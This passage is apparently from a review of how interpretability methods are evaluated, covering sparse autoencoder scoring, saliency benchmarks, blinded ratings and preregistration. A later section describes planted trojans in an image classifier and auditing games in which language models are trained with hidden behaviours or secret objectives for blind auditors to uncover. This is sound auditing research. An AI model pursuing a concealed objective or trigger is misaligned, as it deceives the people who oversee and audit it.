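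The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it seems. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a component of 0.6 perpendicular to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost any concept's direction is nearly perpendicular to a given random one, so training could give a soft-frozen feature a similarity of about 0.6 to a real concept. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when the researchers raised the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the similarity to a concept to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

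The interpretability score depends on which snippets activate a feature, and training can still determine that when the decoder is frozen, which makes the result less surprising. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score did detect this kind of randomness.

The same paper also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The researchers gave each SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features, then counted a direction as recovered if its similarity to some SAE feature was above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones.

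TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for every input, was the exception. It recovered 43% of the directions, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. In that easier setting, another design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of 3,200 directions. A design can therefore reconstruct well while finding almost none of the true features. These failure rates may not carry over to language models, partly because random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 2,304. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions came about as close to the trained version as those of other designs did.

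Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluations, not SAEs in general, and suggest that developers of new designs should show that their designs beat frozen baselines by a large margin.

### Scoring the same feature twice

Another way to check a feature is to retrain the SAE and see whether the feature reappears. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

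The features that nearly always reappeared were far more important to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than the unstable features. They also scored higher on detection, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. This is some support for automated scores, which apparently contain information about which features matter. But the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as though each SAE had divided that region differently, so they were not simply noise.

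van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the SAE fixed and repeated the scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, they changed the collection of text, the random draw of active examples, the language model that wrote the label, or the wording of the label. They measured reliability as:

(variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance of average scores across features is 0.03 and the variance of repeated scores for one feature is 0.01, reliability is 0.75, the usual threshold for "good." If the two variances are swapped, reliability is 0.25, and a feature's rank depends mostly on chance.

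For SAEs on a small Pythia model, the reliability of detection scores was 0.82 when only the wording of the label changed, but 0.18 when the researchers drew new examples from the same text. The reliability of fuzzing scores was only 0.24 when they reworded the label. With new examples, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. The mean detection scores did not reflect this instability, ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, including computer code.

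Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features, so this instability matters less for their conclusion than for using scores to choose individual features for a circuit. It also affects comparisons between SAE designs. Design explained at most 11% of the variation in scores, and where it explained that much, the choice of text explained 50%. Low reliability does not always mean large errors, because reliability can also be low when features are about equally interpretable. The study used only one grading model, so its results may not hold for others. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the reliability, as a minimum condition for comparing designs, not as proof that a score measures interpretability.

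### Do higher scores mean better steering?

If an interpretability score measures something useful, SAEs with higher scores should give people better control over a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They steered each model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it generated text. A language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so unreadable text scores zero even if it is full of the concept.

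For each of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the researchers checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if this is true of every pair and −1 if it is true of none, was 0.298, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if interpretability and steering were unrelated. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (tau = 0.54) and not detectable among the least sparse.

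Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, still far below the maximum of 2. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after selection, with a tau of −0.07. But this tau compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its steering score after selection. Suppose a less interpretable SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE scores higher both before and after selection, but it improves by 100% while the other improves by 200%. The result therefore shows only that interpretability did not predict which SAEs would improve by the largest percentage.

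One plausible reason the link is modest is that a label usually describes the text that activates a feature, whereas steering depends on what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. No simple description covers the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. A researcher who discarded low-scoring features would have lost it, although its effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore also proposed scoring features by how interpretable their effects on the output are.

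### Deleting the pixels that a map marks

Saliency maps also have numerical tests. In a deletion test, researchers cover the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops. A larger drop is supposed to mean that the map is more faithful.

But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar.

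Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this comparison. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. By this test, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all ranked pixels worse than a random ordering and no better than a simple edge filter, although they had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained.

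SmoothGrad, whose maps people often prefer because they look less noisy, also did worse than random removal and was often worse than the single map it was meant to improve. It did far better than random removal when the researchers squared the gradients before averaging them. In the earlier example with four noisy copies, ordinary averaging gave 0 for the background pixel and 0.75 for the object pixel. Averaging the squares gives about 0.50 and 0.58, so the background pixel stays on the map. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the improvement, since squaring without averaging helped only slightly.

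They acknowledge that retraining has a drawback, because the network in the test is no longer the one that the map explains. Suppose a faithful map shows that the horse classifier relies on a copyright watermark, and researchers remove the watermark from every image and retrain. The new network can learn to recognize the horses themselves. Its accuracy then hardly drops, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

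The benchmark also seems to favor smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed maps. The researchers suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred their maps, the difference largely disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps, both in ROAR and in its successor, ROAD. This is probably because neighboring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than the whole patches that a blurry map removes. Smooth patches are also part of Grad-CAM's visual appeal, so these benchmarks may favor the same quality that human viewers do.

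Researchers who do not retrain have to decide what to put in place of the missing pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, tested how much this choice matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers removed patches in order of importance and averaged the model's confidence over all the removals, so a lower score is better. In attention masking, the model ignores a patch instead of receiving a false value for it.

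| Ranking of patches | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

Every method looks about as good as a random order with black patches, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse, but all three are clearly better than random with attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention patterns, narrowly ranks first with black patches, as Grad-CAM does with white ones. Someone who wanted to recommend either method could find a version of the test to support it.

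The ranking also depends on which kinds of map are compared. Some maps explain a particular class, while those based only on attention are the same for every class. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM easily outperforms a plain attention map, scoring 0.336 against 0.407 (lower is better). But when the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, so that neither method used class-specific information, it scored 0.475, worse than the attention map. The study covers one task and a classifier with 57% accuracy, so its ranking may not apply elsewhere, but it does show that the ranking depends on the protocol.

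### What researchers gain from a score

Scores allow some research that inspection does not. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million features would cost $200. Heap and colleagues could not have compared so many models, layers and kinds of random weights by reading snippets. A score can also be plainly bad, as it was for the noise control, while a researcher who reads snippets until a pattern appears has no similar signal to give up.

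But people choose what a score measures, so the score reflects their preferences. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), an October paper on a language model designed to be easier to interpret, relies on an automated score of 0.866, against 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The paper justifies the score by citing its close agreement with human judgments of interpretability. The score therefore saves the work of human readers but keeps their preference for features that are easy to describe. It could improve because the features became simpler, whereas the numbers in the tanh episode improved while the features became harder to read.

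Using language models to score labels introduces the models' own biases. In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues describe a "self-referential" loop in which language models both write the labels and grade them, so one model's mistake may pass another's grading. They also point out that a low score can result from either an incoherent feature or a bad label. Their system compares labels from three generators and grades from three metrics, and sends doubtful cases to a person.

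An average score also omits details that a reader would notice immediately in examples. If the same word is highlighted in all twenty snippets, the reader can see that the feature may respond only to that word, but a score of 0.87 doesn't show whether the features are single words or abstract concepts. *Sparse Transformer* also displays 20 randomly chosen neurons, so readers can check what kind of feature produced its score.

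## Do blinding, advance hypotheses and planted answers reduce bias?

Showing randomly chosen neurons stops researchers from picking the best examples, but they can still see what they hope to see in those neurons. Blinding helps because a rater who doesn't know which method produced a feature can't favor that method. Interpretability researchers have used blinded ratings in a few small studies, and in at least one, a new method did worse in the ratings than on its metrics. Unlike blinding alone, planted answers can also show that a convincing explanation is wrong.

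### Rating features without knowing their source

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic tested whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid judging a unit only by its top examples, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals in total:

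| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether the unit's effect on them is clearly different in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks on the third item rule out the point for the fourth. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. These figures leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active.

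Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the blinding was probably incomplete, because the difference Jermyn was looking for also reveals the source. Anyone who expects neurons to respond to unrelated things will suspect that a jumble of unrelated text came from a neuron.

The rubric also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. The instructions told the rater to form the interpretation from both the activating text and the output tokens that the feature affects, and the third item then used those same tokens to help confirm it. The third item is therefore not an independent check, even though SAE training does not use a feature's effect on the model's output.

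Blinding matters more when two methods produce similar output, because a slight preference can then decide the result. Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed the gated SAE, which needed about half as many active features as the standard SAE for a similar reconstruction. They considered such metrics imperfect proxies, citing the tanh episode, so they also ran what they called a small double-blind study.

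Five people rated 150 features from one language model, and seven rated 192 from another. Half the features came from gated SAEs and half from the older design, and the raters saw them in random order. For each feature, they tried to write an explanation and answered "yes," "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the gated SAE features averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that the gated SAE features were at least comparable, but not that they were better.

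The study also dealt with differences between raters, which had been very large in the work of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Each rater judged equal numbers of features of both designs from the same place in the same model, so a lenient rater raised the scores of both designs. The blinding had one lapse, a technical problem that let raters know when a feature came from the attention layers of the second model, but they still did not know which design had produced it.

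Even a well-blinded rating can miss an important difference if the rater is asked the wrong question. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared SAEs with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. A rater judged 50 random features of each kind in shuffled order and found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. But 16 of the interpretable SAE features responded to a particular token whatever the context, compared with six of the transcoder features. Counting only the interpretable features that depended on context widens the gap to 35 for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE.

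None of these studies had people rate the same features again with the sources visible, so they do not measure how much bias the blinding removed.

### Telling a trained network from a random one

Anthropic's researchers also trained an SAE on a version of their model with random weights. Many of its features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure, and invited readers to browse the features and judge. They reported no blinding for this comparison, so they may have tried harder to interpret features they knew came from the trained model.

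A blinded version would be cheap. A rater sees 20 pairs of features, each with one feature from the trained network and one from the random network, and picks the one from the trained network. With guessing, all 2²⁰ sequences of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 15,504 of them contain exactly 15 right answers. Adding the sequences with 16 to 20 right answers gives:

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

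A rater who gets 15 or more right has therefore probably noticed something that depends on training, but that score would not show that any label is correct or that the model uses the features. The rater might succeed just by rejecting every feature that highlights the same word in all its snippets, since Heap and colleagues found such features especially common in random networks. To prevent this, researchers could pair features that respond to a similar variety of tokens.

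A score below 15 would be weak evidence that the networks look alike. Someone who can pick the trained network 60% of the time has only a 13% chance of reaching 15, and even someone who is right 75% of the time has only a 62% chance. The test would need roughly 150 pairs to detect the 60% rater four times out of five. Researchers would also have to report every rater they tested, because if 20 people guess at random, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 34%.

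### Explaining a feature before reading its examples

A striking list of examples can suggest the wrong label even when the feature's source is hidden. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes nine blind case studies that reversed the usual order of reading examples first. The researchers chose random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small and used the network's weights and activations to work out what each feature should respond to before reading the text that activated it.

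They worried that confirmation bias might lead a researcher who has already read the examples to look only for circuits that fit them. They also worried that the researcher might ignore a false connection produced by the method because it does not fit, and so overestimate how well the method works.

For one feature, the researchers took a passage that activated it strongly but kept the words hidden. They traced the activation back to features in earlier layers and calculated which tokens in the model's vocabulary would directly activate those features most. These were semicolons at the position where the feature was active, years such as 1973 just before it, and surnames and an opening parenthesis further back. The researchers guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in lists of academic citations, and the examples confirmed this.

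Many of the examples also had a comma before the year, which the analysis had not predicted. When the researchers tested the comma, it made almost no difference to the feature's activation, which was about 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it. Someone who started from the examples might have included the comma in the label.

Other guesses were less successful. The researchers expected one feature to respond to several synonyms of "caught," but it responded only to "caught" itself. They expected another to respond to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. The paper counts this as a failure, along with a feature whose strongest examples fit the guess but whose weaker ones did not. If the researchers had read the examples before guessing, they could easily have adjusted their explanations to fit and never noticed these mistakes.

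One weakness of the method is that first-layer features often stand for single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal much of the hidden passage. In most of the case studies, the researchers therefore avoided seeing which of these features were active. Another weakness is that they graded their own guesses, sometimes generously. For example, they counted as a success the guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable but sometimes responded to Cyrillic text.

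For a stricter test, an outside judge could try to match the nine guesses to nine shuffled lists of examples. Random matching gets one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. The main drawback is the labor, since researchers must trace connections by hand for each case study. The procedure also works only for methods that let researchers predict what a feature responds to without seeing the text.

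### Planted faults in an image classifier

A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier to test whether interpretability methods could help people find them. One trigger, a small picture of a smiley face, made the network answer "bullfrog." Other triggers were visual styles, such as wood grain, or objects that occurred naturally in photographs, such as a fork.

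The researchers tested nine methods that synthesize images or search for natural ones to reveal what triggers a given answer. For each method, they generated 100 images per trojan and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective, so they could not choose the most convincing ones by eye. They showed the images to 100 people, who tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

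Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method reached 50% on average. Combining all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods reliably revealed the visual styles.

Feature visualizations of the same output unit were among the most helpful or the least helpful images, depending on how the software constructed them. The constraints used to construct an image, which researchers had often chosen for how the result looked, can therefore determine whether people find a fault.

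The planted answers prevented the researchers from deciding after the fact what counted as a correct interpretation, but some conflicts of interest remained. Casper had helped develop the three methods the paper names as best, and his team chose the trojans and designed the survey.

Casper and colleagues gave saliency maps an easier test, using images that already contained the trigger. They compared each map with the trigger's true location. Most of the 16 methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

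### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so Casper and colleagues think real faults may be much harder to find. They also chose triggers that most people would recognize and gave participants a list of options, which someone debugging a real model would not have. These advantages make the low scores more discouraging. Even so, they warn against dismissing a tool because of results from 12 trojans and one survey format.

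They consider the natural objects the most realistic triggers. A network that labels any photograph containing a fork as a cicada has learned the connection much as an ordinary network learns to connect forks with food. The trojans with natural-object triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the others.

Auditing games apply the same idea to language models. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, such as pursuing a secret objective, and an auditor who does not know what it is tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in 2025. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how researchers now use such games to evaluate tools, by measuring how much better an auditor does with a tool than without it. Because the auditor is blind to the planted answer, they cannot steer the investigation toward it.

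In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors. Tools that used only a model's responses to prompts worked best overall, though tools that used its internals helped with some models. Models trained on documents describing a behavior were easier to audit than models trained on sample conversations showing it. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the behavior.

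Fine-tuning may also change only a small, easily interpreted part of a model, while a harmful behavior that develops during ordinary training could be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many types of model because nobody knows which type most resembles future models. *Would this change your answer?* likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will help with natural ones.

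An interpretability tool may also get credit for good questioning if an auditor can discover the hidden behavior just by asking the model the right questions. *Pando* (2026) avoids this by training language models to follow artificial rules. Each input has ten named fields, and the model answers yes or no according to a decision tree. An agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs, with or without the tool's output, and must predict the answers to new ones.

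A simplified case shows how the tool can help. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no fields, and the tree checks one field and then, depending on the result, one of two others. There are 10 × 9 × 9 ways to choose the fields, counting cases where both branches check the same one, and 2⁴ ways to assign the answers, which makes 12,960 trees. If the agent has seen ten random answers, a wrong tree has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching them all, so around a dozen wrong trees will fit. A tool that identifies the right fields would eliminate most of them. Researchers can also check the tool directly, because they know which fields the tree uses. The drawback is that real models seldom follow such tidy rules.

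### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Researchers can avoid artificial cases by testing a method on a natural mechanism already worked out by other means. For example, GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues traced this ability partly to neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In the neurons they showed, the boundary between promoted and suppressed years moves as the starting year changes.

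Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests Ameisen and colleagues' method on this task. The researchers traced one prompt, ranked features by their influence on the answer, and hand-picked some with "particularly clear or interesting interpretations." They then varied the starting year and drew heatmaps of the years each feature promoted.

The match was only partial. The top-activating examples for one of the most influential features suggested that it picked out the larger years in a passage. But its heatmap showed that it strongly promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another feature had the opposite discrepancy. Its heatmap depended on the exact starting year, but its top examples covered many numbers. A third influential feature promoted small numbers, which seemed wrong for the task.

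Goodfire suggests two possible reasons. The heatmaps measured each feature in isolation, and selecting features from several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. Goodfire still sees the result as support for the method, because the method found relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments.

This conclusion would be stronger if the researchers had not known the answer. They called several features "greater-than" features, but someone who had seen only the first heatmap might have called them "large numbers." A known mechanism is also less certain than a planted one because researchers had to interpret the model to find it. When two methods disagree about a known mechanism, either may be wrong, or each may have found a different part of it.

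### Committing to a test in advance

Researchers have no planted answers for most of what they want to know about real models, but they can still preregister a study by recording the hypothesis, the data and the planned analysis before seeing the results. This prevents them from adjusting any of the three until the result looks good.

Choosing which result to report after seeing the data can greatly increase the chance of a false positive. Suppose an intervention does nothing, but researchers try it at 12 layers and report the layer with the largest effect. If each layer independently has a 5% chance of giving a significant result by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Naming the layer in advance reduces the chance of a false positive to 5%, but if the intervention does work, the researchers may name the wrong layer and miss the effect. They could instead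 choose the layer using half their prompts and test it on the other half.

Preregistration is possible for narrow claims about circuits, as He and colleagues have shown, and Chapagai and colleagues specified hypotheses in advance for their study of chest X-rays. A recorded prediction is useful only if it could easily have failed. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Predicting that the feature would work on web text would have exposed this problem, but a prediction that it would be active in more chats would have tested little.

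Researchers can also commit in advance to showing a random sample. Anthropic's online display lets readers sort features randomly to see an unbiased selection. This corrects the impression left by hand-picked examples, but small samples provide little evidence about rare problems. If 20 random features all look good, as many as 14% of the features in the dictionary could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. A random sample will probably also miss the rare feature that makes a discovery interesting, so researchers may want to show selected examples as well and explain how they chose them.

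Lan and colleagues want such checks to continue after publication. In 2026 they proposed an online platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial findings that do not fit into a paper. Much of this material already exists in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where others may never find it. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing on random data and reporting failures. Auditors could trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on.

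The platform could reduce the bias that arises when researchers publish only their successes, but Lan and colleagues admit that it would be much less useful without active participation. They point to similar standards in other fields, including biology's minimum reporting requirements for certain genetic experiments. In interpretability, the platform is still a proposal. Barez and colleagues, who offer their own five-dimension evaluation framework, describe interpretability's standards as still evolving.

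### Why auditors may not notice cherry-picking

Later review cannot easily replace rules set in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received a loan with a higher income. Many such explanations can be true at once, so the bank can choose the one that suits it.

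They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the criterion that the provider really uses. In one of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would get her the loan are:

| Change | Number of features changed | Distance from her actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000 and male | 2 | 1.044 |
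| Income of €26,000, permanent job and age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it should give the first one, which reveals that the model uses gender. A bank that wants to hide this can give the second and claim that it always minimizes distance. Both criteria are reasonable, so an auditor who learns of the criterion only afterward cannot tell that the bank switched criteria.

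Hinns and colleagues considered auditors with three levels of access, including full access to the procedure for generating explanations. Even with full access, auditors often could not detect cherry-picking, because ordinary choices in the procedure changed the explanations' measured quality more than cherry-picking did. This made the selected explanations statistically indistinguishable from the rest. Auditors who reproduce an explanation can confirm that the procedure generates it, but they don't learn what the provider left out.

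The study did not test heatmaps or circuits, so its detection rates may not apply to them. But circuit researchers also have many explanations to choose from. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. An outside team could replicate a published circuit exactly without learning that the original researchers had discarded 20 less attractive ones. This limits what a review platform can achieve, unless researchers also post the results they rejected. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures and limits on the provider's choices, rather than trying to detect manipulation later.

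### Leaving room for exploration

Strict plans could prevent the discoveries that Olah and Jermyn value most, such as the unexpected fault in the tanh SAEs. Lan and colleagues agree that a young field benefits from free exploration and that good practice is still unclear. But they think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to begin setting minimum standards, and that these should remain open to revision.

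Researchers can still explore one set of prompts without a plan, write down the most interesting hypothesis, and test it on prompts they have not yet examined. This is easier in interpretability than in medicine, because a team can often run a model on thousands of new sentences in minutes, while a new medical sample may require hundreds of patients. If the hypothesis is about language models in general, the team also has to test it on other models.

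Cheating is also easier when experiments are easy to run. A researcher can run the confirming test privately, see that it works, and preregister it the next day. Readers would not be able to tell from the date on the plan. A second team could prevent this by choosing the new prompts and keeping them secret until the first team has submitted its predictions.
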